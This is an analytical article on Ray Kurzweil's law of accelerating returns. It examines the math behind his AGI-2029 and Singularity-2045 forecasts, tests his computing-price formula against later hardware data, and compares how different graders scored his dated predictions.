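# Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns as a method for forecasting AGI

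## How Kurzweil gets from exponential curves to AGI in 2029

The law of accelerating returns is the claim that each stage of a technology supplies the tools for building the next, so the technology's power per unit of cost grows exponentially or faster. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on early text and speech recognition and later became a principal researcher at Google, proposed the law. Since 1999 he has forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the general intellectual abilities of a human, will arrive by 2029. He expects a much larger transformation, the Singularity, around 2045.

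Kurzweil compares the price-performance of computing with an estimate of how many calculations per second a human brain performs. Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed amount of inflation-adjusted money buys, which he measures in calculations per second (cps) per $1,000. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by a constant factor in each unit of time, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis is a factor of ten. Kurzweil extends the line for machines until it reaches the level for brains, then allows some further years for the software.

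### The law and the chart of 49 machines

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, describes technology as an evolutionary process that builds on its own results. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, so better computers reduce the time needed to develop even better ones. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into improving it, and the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. He calls this double exponential growth, which curves upward on a logarithmic chart. He also applies the law beyond computers. In an interview that the Computer History Museum (2013) published, his examples include the number of DNA base pairs that laboratories sequence in a year and the amount of data they collect about the brain.

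Kurzweil argues that computing as a whole keeps improving exponentially even though no single way of building computers improves forever. He calls technical approaches such as vacuum tubes and integrated circuits "paradigms". In his account, each paradigm follows an S-curve, with progress that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as the approach nears its limit. Engineers then move to another approach with more room to improve, and the successive S-curves together form one continuing exponential. Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every 24 months, describes only the latest paradigm in this account. In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

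Kurzweil anticipates the objection that exponential growth always ends when some resource runs out, as when rabbits in Australia ran short of food and space. He replies that technology draws on nearly unlimited resources, namely the tools that each generation passes to the next and the ingenuity of people in changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy limit computation but doesn't expect to reach that limit this century. His reply is a reason to expect progress to continue in some form, but not to expect a new paradigm to be ready just when the old one flattens. For that, he relies on the historical record, in which computing has changed paradigms at least four times.

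In the essay's central chart, Kurzweil plots 49 well-known calculators and computers by the computing speed that $1,000 in constant dollars buys. They range from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, through relay, vacuum-tube and transistor machines, to personal computers with integrated circuits. He was surprised that the points did not form a straight line even on a logarithmic scale. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The doubling rate greatly affects forecast dates, since a thousandfold gain takes thirty years at the first of those rates and ten at the last.

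### The model behind the curve

Kurzweil backs the chart with a small mathematical model. V stands for the power of computing (cps per unit of cost), W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t for time. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge:

V = C₁·W

Knowledge accumulates, and it does so in proportion to the computing power that designers have to work with:

W = C₂·∫V dt, or equivalently dW/dt = C₂·V

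Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C₁·C₂·W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W₀·e^(C₁·C₂·t), and V rises at the same rate.

This gives a constant doubling time, whereas the chart has a shrinking one. Kurzweil therefore brings in N, the amount that people spend on computation, and lets it grow exponentially on a schedule of its own, N = C₃·e^(C₄·t). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to all the computing in use, which is N times V:

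dW/dt = C₁·C₂·N·W

The growth rate of W is now C₁·C₂·N, which rises exponentially because N does. The solution is a double exponential, with W₀ as a constant that sets the scale:

W = W₀·exp[(C₁·C₂·C₃/C₄)·e^(C₄·t)]

The 2001 essay contains an algebra error. Kurzweil gives the solution as V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t) and calls it a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). Its exponent grows only as t², so the growth rate increases linearly, not exponentially. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his next book on the subject, gives the correct solution.

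The formula that he fits to the twentieth-century machines is a true double exponential in both places:

log₁₀(cps per $1,000) = 6.00·(20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

The fitted formula gives 10⁻⁵ cps for 1900, or roughly one calculation a day for $1,000, and about 2.5 billion cps for 2000. The implied doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to two years in the late 1950s, 1.2 years in 2000 and eleven months in 2023, which agrees fairly well with the rates Kurzweil reads off the chart. The error in the printed solution has little effect on the forecast. A t² curve through the same values for 1900 and 2000 would reach his figure for the brain only about two years sooner than the fitted formula.

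A more awkward problem is that the fitted formula is hard to reconcile with the model. In the model the growth rate of V is proportional to N, and in the formula that growth rate rises by a factor of 20.40/6.00, or 3.4, in a hundred years. Spending on computation would therefore have risen only 3.4-fold during the twentieth century, when computing grew from census tabulators to an industry with sales above $100 billion a year. The model offers a reason why such a curve might bend upward, but it does not produce the formula's numbers, which come from fitting a curve to data. The equations also have no term for a paradigm or its exhaustion, so the S-curves, on which much of the verbal argument depends, have no counterpart in the mathematics.

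In the 2005 appendix Kurzweil also tries other assumptions. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to W², it would become infinite at a definite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. He rejects this because matter and energy appear finite and because the data to date fit a double exponential. He then derives a double exponential without assuming growth in spending. He argues that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n·log n, and that if knowledge benefits from a similar effect, then dW/dt = W + W·ln W, which does have a double exponential solution. But he gets three different growth laws from equally loose premises, which suggests that he chooses among them by how well they fit the chart.

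### From the curve to a brain for $1,000

Kurzweil places the brain on the same axis by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by an average of 10³ connections per neuron and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2×10¹⁶ cps. He assumes that the computing happens mainly in the connections, and he calls the total conservatively high.

The fitted formula reaches 2×10¹⁶ cps, a brain's worth of computing, for $1,000 in late 2023. Kurzweil's own date is "around the year 2023". By the same calculation, that much computing would cost one cent in about 2037, and the computing power of ten billion brains, his round number for the human race, would cost $1,000 in about 2049.

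Elsewhere in the same essay, he writes that personal computers will match the brain "by around 2020", in line with his earlier predictions. For that year, the formula gives only about an eighteenth of the required speed. He also expects $1,000 in 2030 to buy the equivalent of about a thousand brains, where the formula gives about 140. A timeline of his forecasts in Computerwoche, a German computing weekly, gives much the same figures for 2020 and 2030. The rounder dates look like older predictions that he kept using alongside the formula.

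It is also unclear what Kurzweil counts as a calculation. He states that his figures from 2000 onward assume the kind used by neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples. He takes these calculations to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor, a difference equivalent to about six years of progress. The printed formula gives 2023 without including this discount. If the 2023 date does depend on the discount, ordinary processors would not match the brain for $1,000 until about 2029 or 2030.

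Kurzweil thinks errors of this size matter little, because on a steep enough curve they cause only short delays. He argues this in response to the physicist Roger Penrose, who suggested that tiny structures inside neurons perform quantum computing. Kurzweil calculates that even if such structures made each neuron a thousand times more complex, the delay would be about nine years, and that a factor of a million would add 17. The formula gives the same results to within a year. But the delays are this short only if the curve keeps getting steeper. At a steady doubling every two years, a factor of a million takes forty years.

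### Why AGI comes later than the hardware

Kurzweil calls hardware as fast as the brain "necessary but not sufficient" for a machine to think, and in Edge's *The Singularity*, the text of a talk, he describes the software as the more controversial half of his forecast. He thinks a machine also needs the right organisation and content, and that the brain is the most promising place to find them.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil describes how this reverse-engineering would work. Researchers could slice a frozen brain into very thin layers and record every neuron and connection. Scanners outside the skull would gain resolution with each generation, and by about 2030 robots the size of blood cells could travel through the capillaries and scan the tissue from within. Engineers would then work out what each region computes and build a program that does the same, without having to copy every connection.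 The genome holds only about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, so Kurzweil estimates that the brain's initial design fits into roughly a hundred million bytes, with much repetition within each region. His example is Lloyd Watts's software model of part of the human auditory system, which locates and identifies sounds in real time. He also cites a suggestion by the roboticist Hans Moravec and others that efficient simulations of this kind need about 1,000 times less computation than the neurons could in theory perform.

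Kurzweil again derives the timing from exponential trends. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) gives hardware and software a chapter each. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the book's software argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. According to this reconstruction, the resolution of brain scanning doubles every year, as does the quantity of scanning data and models, and researchers quickly turn new data into working models. Understanding of the brain should therefore grow exponentially too. Kurzweil concludes that both hardware and software will be ready for a computer to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges converse by text with a machine and with humans and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil takes passing a demanding version of it as the sign of human-level intelligence.

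Kurzweil calculates the hardware date with a formula, but the roughly six years he adds to reach AGI in 2029 come from a judgment about neuroscience. A yearly doubling of scanning resolution only shows how fast the data improve. To get a date from it, a forecaster would also need to know how much resolution is enough and how long it takes to turn a complete map of the brain into a working mind. AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil never measures software progress in years or against hardware progress. He had already published the 2029 date in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The nearest equivalent in his 2001 essay is a hardware forecast that the combined power of machines will overtake that of human brains before 2030.

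### The separate argument for 2045

Kurzweil bases his date for the Singularity on total computing capacity. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, he starts from the early 2030s, when he expects $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ cps and the world to spend about $10¹² a year on computation. That sum is a billion times $1,000, so each year's purchases would add at least 10²⁶ cps, about as much as all living human brains together. He thinks this would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough to count as the Singularity. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ cps, so the same annual spending would add a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which he considers a profound enough change.

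The weak step is the choice of a billion. AI Impacts finds no reason why a disruption should wait for that multiple, or why the events of the early 2030s would not count as one. The figure might serve as an upper bound, a level by which something drastic should have happened. AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares one year's production of hardware with the whole stock of human brains, though it considers this minor as long as machines last only a few years. A larger problem is that Kurzweil infers machines will surpass people because they have some advantages, such as accuracy and constant operation at full capacity, when a machine can have those and still be worse overall.

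Kurzweil's round numbers also don't fit his formula very well. The formula reaches 10¹⁷ calculations per second per $1,000 in about 2026 and 10²⁶ in about 2049, which is the date in the 2005 appendix. His round numbers go from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, which would require a doubling every five or six months, while the formula has one every eight or nine months in that period. A few years' difference hardly matters in a forecast four decades long, but it means that 2045 depends on his choice of threshold on an approximate curve, and no calculation singles out that year.

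### What the 2005 and 2024 books changed

The 2005 book kept the fitted formula but halved the estimate for the brain to 10¹⁶ cps. This change moves the formula's result by less than a year, so the book could keep 2023 as the hardware date. The new estimate is for what Kurzweil calls functional simulation, which reproduces what each brain region does. Simulating the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹ cps.

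*The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) keeps both 2029 and 2045 but changes more of the reasoning. Kurzweil's new chart of price-performance, covering 1939 to 2023, shows what he calls "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, whereas the main point of the 2001 chart was that the line was not straight. He now gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, slower than the yearly doubling he reported at the turn of the century, and calculates that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005.

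Kurzweil also now credits neural networks with many layers, rather than brain scans, as the route to the software. He discussed the idea with the researcher Frank Rosenblatt in 1964, but it became practical only in the mid-2010s, when hardware was cheap enough and there were enough training examples. He describes this kind of machine learning as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, but it doesn't require anyone to map the brain first. The software therefore depends much more on the price of computing than it did in his earlier argument. His standard for success is still the Turing test, under strict rules that he agreed for a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. He now describes the Singularity in more personal terms, predicting that by 2045 people will connect their brains to computers in the cloud and extend their minds "many millions-fold".

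Kurzweil has apparently lowered his estimate for the brain again, to 10¹⁴ cps, according to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blogger's review of the book. Moravec had arrived at the same order of magnitude, 100 trillion instructions per second (Grace 2015). The reviewer adds that Kurzweil has a fallback if the figure proves too low, since he expects enough computing soon afterwards to simulate the protein activity in every neuron. Solving the 2001 formula for each estimate gives the following dates.

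| Estimate of the brain's computation | Where it comes from | Year in which the formula reaches it for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ cps | 2024 book, according to the review | 2016 |
| 10¹⁶ cps | 2005 book, functional simulation | 2022 |
| 2×10¹⁶ cps | 2001 essay | 2023 |
| 10¹⁹ cps | 2005 book, every important nonlinearity | 2031 |

Between 2001 and 2024, Kurzweil's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain fell by a factor of 200. That was enough to bring the formula's hardware date forward by seven years, but his AGI forecast stayed at 2029. The forecast is therefore not set by when machines reach the brain's computing power.

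## Whether computing prices have followed the curve

Kurzweil fitted his formula to twentieth-century machines and published it in 2001, so prices over the following quarter-century are a fair test of it. The formula's doubling time keeps shrinking, which over two decades produces much more growth than a steady exponential would.

### Kurzweil's own later figures

The formula implies that price-performance would rise about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. Kurzweil's 2024 book reports an 11,200-fold rise, which is still exponential growth but only about a twentieth of that. Even constant growth at the formula's 2005 rate, with no further acceleration, would have produced a rise of about 60,000-fold.

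The book's figures do contain a slight acceleration. Kurzweil also estimates that a dollar buys about 1.6 trillion times as much computing as it did in 1959. Dividing that by the 11,200-fold gain since 2005 leaves a gain of about 143 million times over the 46 years to 2005. Computing per dollar therefore doubled every 20 months before 2005 and every 16 months after. The formula predicts doubling times of about 18 months for the earlier period and 12 for the later one. The acceleration is smaller than he predicted and hardly shows on a chart that covers more than fifteen orders of magnitude, so "roughly straight" fairly describes his new line.

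### The price of AI chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, offers a check that doesn't depend on Kurzweil's choice of machines. It divides the total computing performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which is a doubling every 1.7 years. Under Kurzweil's formula, it would have more than doubled every year in this period.

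The series covers only twelve quarters, and growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But a longer comparison gives a similar overall rate. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016. The formula gives an improvement of about 770 times over those nine years.

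The formula is further off on the level of computing performance per dollar than on its growth rate. Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, so an 8-bit operation counts as eight. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4×10¹² bit-operations per second, equivalent to 1.75×10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second for $1,000. The formula gives 1.1×10¹⁷ for the same date, about 630 times as much. It gives the actual 2025 figure by the middle of 2017, so prices were more than eight years behind the formula.

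AI chips are the right hardware for this comparison, since Kurzweil specified neural-network calculations for the years after 2000. But the size of the shortfall depends on what counts as a calculation, which chip is used and which year's dollars are used. US consumer prices rose by nearly 90% between 2000 and 2025, so if Kurzweil's constant dollars are from about 2000, his $1,000 is almost $1,900 now. The table below, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, shows the effect of each choice.

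| Chip and way of counting | Operations per second for $1,000 | Formula is higher by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| Average chip, 16-bit operations | 8.8×10¹³ | 1,260 |
| Average chip, 8-bit operations | 1.75×10¹⁴ | 630 |
| Average chip, 8-bit, dollars of 2000 | 3.3×10¹⁴ | 335 |
| Google's TPU v6e, 8-bit operations | 4.5×10¹⁴ | 245 |
| Google's TPU v6e, 8-bit, dollars of 2000 | 8.5×10¹⁴ | 130 |

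The TPU v6e has the best price-performance in the data, partly because Google designs the chip for its own use and Epoch AI prices it near the cost of procurement. An outside buyer would probably pay more. All the figures are peak speeds from specification sheets and exclude the rest of the server, whereas Kurzweil's 2001 chart covered whole computers. A stricter accounting would therefore widen the gap. By any of these measures, the gap is between two and a little over three orders of magnitude.

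### What this does to the hardware date

Kurzweil argued that errors in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity matter little because the curve is so steep. At the formula's rate for 2000, price-performance grows tenfold in about four years, so a tenfold error in the estimate moves the hardware date by about four years. At Epoch AI's rate, the same error moves it by almost six years. The two ends of Kurzweil's range, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁹ cps, differ by five factors of ten.

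| Estimate of the brain's computation | Year in which the formula reaches it for $1,000 | Year in which average AI chips reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ cps | 2016 | around the end of 2024 |
| 10¹⁶ cps | 2022 | 2036 |
| 2×10¹⁶ cps | 2023 | 2037 |
| 10¹⁹ cps | 2031 | 2053 |

The last column counts 8-bit operations and extends the 49% annual growth forward from the end of 2025. For the 2001 estimate of 2×10¹⁶ cps, Epoch AI's confidence interval alone gives a range of 2035 to 2041. The dates for the four estimates span 15 years under the formula and almost 30 under the measured trend. Only the lowest estimate, which Kurzweil apparently adopted in 2024, gives a hardware date that has already passed. He could fairly say that $1,000 now buys a brain's worth of computing, but only by using that estimate. Under the estimate he published with the formula, hardware at this price arrives more than a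 decade late.

### Whether the long record bends upward

The formula fitted the twentieth century well enough. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four long series and finds that the instructions per second a dollar buys have grown tenfold roughly every five years since the 1940s. The formula gives a tenfold gain every six years or slightly less, on average, from 1940 to 2000. But for the cheapest hardware between about 2011 and 2017, AI Impacts finds a tenfold gain only every 10 to 16 years, while the formula gives one every three and a half. This measure holds the precision of the arithmetic fixed, which probably explains some of the difference from Kurzweil's sixteen-month doubling.

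The work of the economist William Nordhaus suggests that the earlier fall in computing prices did not accelerate smoothly. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he estimated the cost of a standardised unit of computing from hand calculation in 1850 to the personal computers of 2006, and found one sharp break in the trend, at about 1944. His figures imply that the cost halved every 19 months between the 1950s and the 1960s, every 29 months between the 1970s and the 1980s, every 11 months between the 1980s and the 1990s, and every 14 months from then to 2000–06. Kurzweil wrote his essay at the end of the fastest period in the series.

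The years before the Second World War matter even more to the shape of the curve. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier version of the study, estimates that computing improved by perhaps a factor of ten over the entire century before the war. Kurzweil's formula gives a gain of about 6,000 times between 1900 and 1940 alone. Nordhaus counts operating costs as well as the price of the machine, which may explain part of the difference. He also warns that his data from before 1945 are subject to large errors, and the same caution applies to any curvature measured from machines of that period. If computing improved slowly until the 1940s and exponentially afterward, a single smooth curve fitted to all the points would still bend upward, but the bend would imply nothing about the next century.

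In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these possibilities formally on six series covering data storage, transmission and calculation, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the record-setting machines. They could reject a plain exponential in all six series, so Kurzweil was right that the doubling time had shrunk over the whole period. They then compared three kinds of faster growth: a power function that becomes infinite at a finite date, two exponentials joined at a break, and Kurzweil's double exponential. They scored each by the Bayesian information criterion, which measures how well a curve fits, with a penalty for extra parameters.

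The double exponential had the third-best fit, but the differences were too small to settle which curve was right. Nagy and colleagues note that the curves nearly coincide within the data and diverge wildly beyond them. They also caution that a good fit to past data is an unreliable guide to future performance. The result is consistent with both Kurzweil's explanation and Nordhaus's, a break around the war. Only later data could distinguish the two, and the figures since 2005 favour a roughly constant rate.

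Defenders of the accelerating curve reply that recent price studies each follow a single paradigm, such as the graphics processor, and so measure the late, flattening part of one S-curve. During the twentieth century, extrapolating a constant rate from such a stretch would have produced forecasts that were too low. This objection is reasonable against a series of twelve quarters, but weaker against the figure of 11,200 times, because Kurzweil's new chart uses the best machine of any kind. Average AI chips are also now far below the curve. To return to it by the end of 2030, their price-performance would have to rise about 37,000-fold in five years, doubling every four months.

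Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used historical costs for 53 technologies to measure how much error to expect in long-range cost forecasts. They model the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. For a forecast τ years ahead that uses m past yearly changes, the expected squared error grows roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m. The first term comes from the shocks and the second from error in estimating the drift. Farmer and Lafond then made more than 6,000 forecasts from past dates, using only earlier data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew about as the model implies, although at the longest horizons progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

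Their values for transistors imply, by a rough calculation, that a 25-year forecast for computing should land within a factor of about 70 of the truth, in either direction, 95% of the time. For the 18 years from 2005 to 2023, the factor is about 30. Kurzweil's twentyfold miss over those 18 years is large but within the 95% range, while every row of the table of chip prices lies outside it. The calculation also limits how exact any hardware date can be, because a factor of 70 amounts to eight or nine years of progress at the transistors' pace, even before counting uncertainty about the brain's computing power.

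### The choice of points and the neglect of chips

A formula with three adjustable numbers will pass close to most sets of points that rise steadily on a logarithmic chart, but its projections beyond them depend heavily on the points at the ends. In Kurzweil's chart, the earliest points are mechanical and electromechanical calculators, whose speed had nothing to do with transistors. They lower and flatten the early part of the curve, so it has to steepen later. The latest points are machines from the 1990s, when computing improved unusually fast. Neither group is a good guide to how quickly chips would improve after 2000.

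Studying how chips work would have helped forecasters more than extrapolating a price curve. For decades, engineers relied on Dennard scaling, the rule that a chip's power consumption depends on its area and not on how many transistors it holds. This let them double the number of transistors and run them faster without the chip overheating. Dennard scaling ended in about 2004, three years after Kurzweil's essay, and clock speeds stalled. Engineers could study the approaching physical limits on power and heat at the time of the essay, but a curve fitted to prices doesn't account for them.

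*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends Nordhaus's series to 2022 using standard benchmark tests of processors. Speed on a single task improved more slowly from about 2005. Throughput, the number of tasks a machine completes in a given time, kept its pace until about 2015 because manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip. The cost of computation has fallen quickly throughout, helped by graphics processors and cloud computing, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. This slowdown is compatible with a law of exponential progress, but it means that the doubling time has lengthened instead of shrinking.

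### Evolutionary history and the 20,000 years

Kurzweil claims that the acceleration is much older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical critique, describes how he draws one curve from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang through life, brains and technology to the Singularity. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil lists how long the steps took: billions of years for primitive cells, tens of millions for the new body plans of the Cambrian explosion, hundreds of thousands for *Homo sapiens*, tens of thousands for fire and the wheel, and a few years for the World Wide Web.

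Unlike computing speeds, these milestones are events that somebody has judged important. People know recent history in more detail, so a list of milestones will cluster near the present whether or not anything has accelerated. For example, the Web gets its own entry, while a billion years of microbial evolution may get only one. Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, has criticised the empirical case for its lack of scientific rigour. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports his argument that a logistic curve fits the data better than an exponential and that the growth of complexity in the universe should have peaked around 1990.

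A logistic curve is S-shaped, and its early part is almost identical to an exponential. The two separate clearly only as growth nears its midpoint, so it is hard to estimate the ceiling from earlier data. This makes Modis's date as uncertain as Kurzweil's. There is no agreed way to measure complexity, so nobody can confirm that it peaked in 1990 or test Kurzweil's version. Modis does show that the milestones, even taken at face value, don't require an exponential.

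The best-known figure in the essay depends on this same idea of measurable progress. Kurzweil writes that the rate of progress doubles every decade and that the twenty-first century will therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The sum works if each decade counts in full at the speed it reaches at its end:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

But progress reaches that speed only on the last day of the decade. If the rate rises continuously, the total is an integral:

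∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

The same shortcut explains Kurzweil's remark that a century of progress will take only 25 years. Counting two and a half decades at their final speeds gives 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 years of progress, whereas continuous growth would take about 30 years to reach that total. He adds that the acceleration is itself increasing, which would raise the totals again, but he gives no rate for this increase. The error of roughly a quarter matters much less than the lack of a defined unit. A year of progress has no definition outside the list of milestones, so nobody could check either figure, 20,000 or 14,800, in 2100.

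### What would count against new paradigms

Kurzweil generally answers evidence of slowing by arguing that a new paradigm replaces an exhausted one. The history of technology gives this some support. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) concludes that short stretches of a technology's record can look like S-curves but that the long-run trend is exponential. In computing, when single processors stopped getting much faster after 2004, buyers with suitable problems moved to graphics processors and then to chips designed for neural networks, and prices continued to fall. Kurzweil was right to expect a successor, though in 2001 he thought it would be three-dimensional circuits.

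This answer, however, makes the formula impossible to test. If fast growth confirms the law and slow growth only means that the next paradigm is on its way, no series of prices can contradict it. A testable version needs a limit on how long the next paradigm may take to arrive. It also needs a fixed definition of a calculation, since moving from 32-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can quadruple the count without any other improvement. It would be strong evidence against the general law if the best available price-performance, measured in this way, grew much more slowly for ten or fifteen years and no new kind of hardware restored the old rate. That hasn't happened. The double exponential is a stricter claim, because it requires each new paradigm to improve faster than the last. By Kurzweil's own count, the period that included graphics processors and AI chips fell short of it by a factor of twenty.

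## How his dated predictions have been graded

*The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the 1999 book in which Kurzweil gave the 2029 date, also predicts what everyday life would be like in 2009 and 2019. Estimates of his accuracy range from 7% to 94%, mainly because the graders counted in very different ways.

### Kurzweil's own scores

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions for that year and that it was unfair to single out seven. He counted 89 as "entirely correct" and another 13 as "essentially correct", or 102 of 108, according to the science journalist John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). Later that year, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed the book they came from item by item and counted 147 predictions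 for 2009. He marked 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% that his admirers usually quote.

Kurzweil uses "essentially correct" for predictions that are a few years late. He argues that he specified his predictions by decade, and that his critics had thought such things were decades or centuries away. For example, he predicted that supercomputers would match his estimate for the brain, 2×10¹⁶ cps, by 2009. When he wrote the report, the fastest machine ran at about an eighth of that speed, and IBM was building one that would reach it in 2012. Three years is a small error for a forecast from the 1990s, but the chapter opens with the words "It is now 2009", so a reader would reasonably take it to be about that year.

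The allowance for lateness adds only eight percentage points to Kurzweil's score, and his generous reading of the wording matters more. He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he includes the printer on the desk, and he expects multi-core processors to raise the total because he counts each core as a computer. He also marks "continuous economic expansion" up to 2009 as correct because the prediction allowed for "occasional corrections", but his own table shows that real US output per person was lower in 2009 than in 2005.

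Kurzweil sometimes grades his own predictions inconsistently. In the chapter on computers, he marks the prediction that people would dictate most text as partially correct, but in the chapter on education he marks nearly the same prediction as wrong. He grades his prediction about speech translation "essentially correct" in one place and "correct" in another, citing the same iPhone app both times.

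### What other graders found

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". Of the marks given by the nine people who answered his call, 42% were on the true side and 46% on the false side. For a second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, the figures were 30% and 57%. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment".

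In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. This time 34 people returned 3,078 judgments, which makes the data much better than the first set, which had only about three judgments per prediction. Half of the judgments were "false" and another 15% were "weakly false". Only 24% were "true" or "weakly true", split evenly between the two.

Dan Luu, a programmer who examined both sets of data, objects that the percentages count individual judgments rather than predictions. When Luu averaged the marks for each of the 105 predictions, only three rounded to "true", while 32 rounded to "false", with averages of 4.5 or more. The objection is correct, but averaging pulls scores toward the middle of the scale, so a prediction needs near-unanimous marks to be rated "true" or "false". By both methods, far more of the predictions for 2019 were false than true.

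Luu's own score for Kurzweil is 7%, but it covers a different set of predictions. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had repeated the 86% figure in an article that cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu graded that list, reading each item strictly and counting near misses as misses.

| Grader | Predictions | True side | False side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
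| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | not comparable |

The rest of each total consists of items that Kurzweil called partially correct or that volunteers could not decide.

### One prediction, several grades

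Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry such as wristwatches, rings, earrings". He marks this as correct, citing phones in pockets, music players worn on sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. Rennie accepts the part about sizes and shapes but doubts the rest.

Four graders who agree about what people wore in 2009 could still grade the sentence differently. Someone who splits it in two would record one true prediction and one false one. Someone who grades it whole might call it partly true. A strict grader would call it false, because few people in 2009 wore a ring or an earring with a computer in it. A grader who allows a delay of several years could point to the smartwatches that became popular in the following decade.

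### Why the scores differ so much

Graders have no standard way to divide a chapter into predictions. Kurzweil counts his three sentences about intelligent roads that would steer cars on long journeys as a single wrong prediction. Armstrong's list includes the remark that local roads would still be mostly conventional as a separate prediction, and at least one volunteer marked it true. Kurzweil's divisions are also uneven. He counts a phrase saying that a personal computer "also serves as her phone" as one correct prediction, but combines five sentences about intelligent assistants into one that he grades as partially correct.

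Graders also differ in how much credit they give for partial truth. Armstrong first graded ten random predictions himself and found five true to some extent. Another grader put the figure at 10% to 20%. The figures differ because Armstrong rated a prediction "weakly true" if most of it held up, while the other grader required every part to be right.

Some of Kurzweil's predictions were vague enough to be already true when he made them. In a 2005 talk, he said that computers would "disappear" by 2010. Rennie points out that this is plainly false if taken literally. If it means only that small devices would take over much of what computers did, it was already true, since BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002. Rennie also questions how original the successful predictions were. Kurzweil's 1990 book rightly foresaw ordinary people using computer networks for information and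 services, but by 1987 the French were already doing so on almost three million Minitel terminals.

Easy predictions raise a score as much as hard ones do. The volunteers' highest-rated prediction for 2019 was that the human underclass would continue to be an issue. Armstrong defends it because many people in 1999 expected utopian changes, and it is hard to judge in hindsight what was obvious then. The second-highest, which was more specific, was that people would try to protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

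Many predictions succeed or fail together. All the assessors agreed on only five of the predictions for 2019, and they marked all five false. These five concern convincing virtual touch or lifelike projections of people who are somewhere else, so a single failure of virtual reality counts several times. Successes can also count several times. Kurzweil marks four consecutive predictions about reading and navigation aids for blind people as correct, largely because of one phone-based reading machine sold by his own company.

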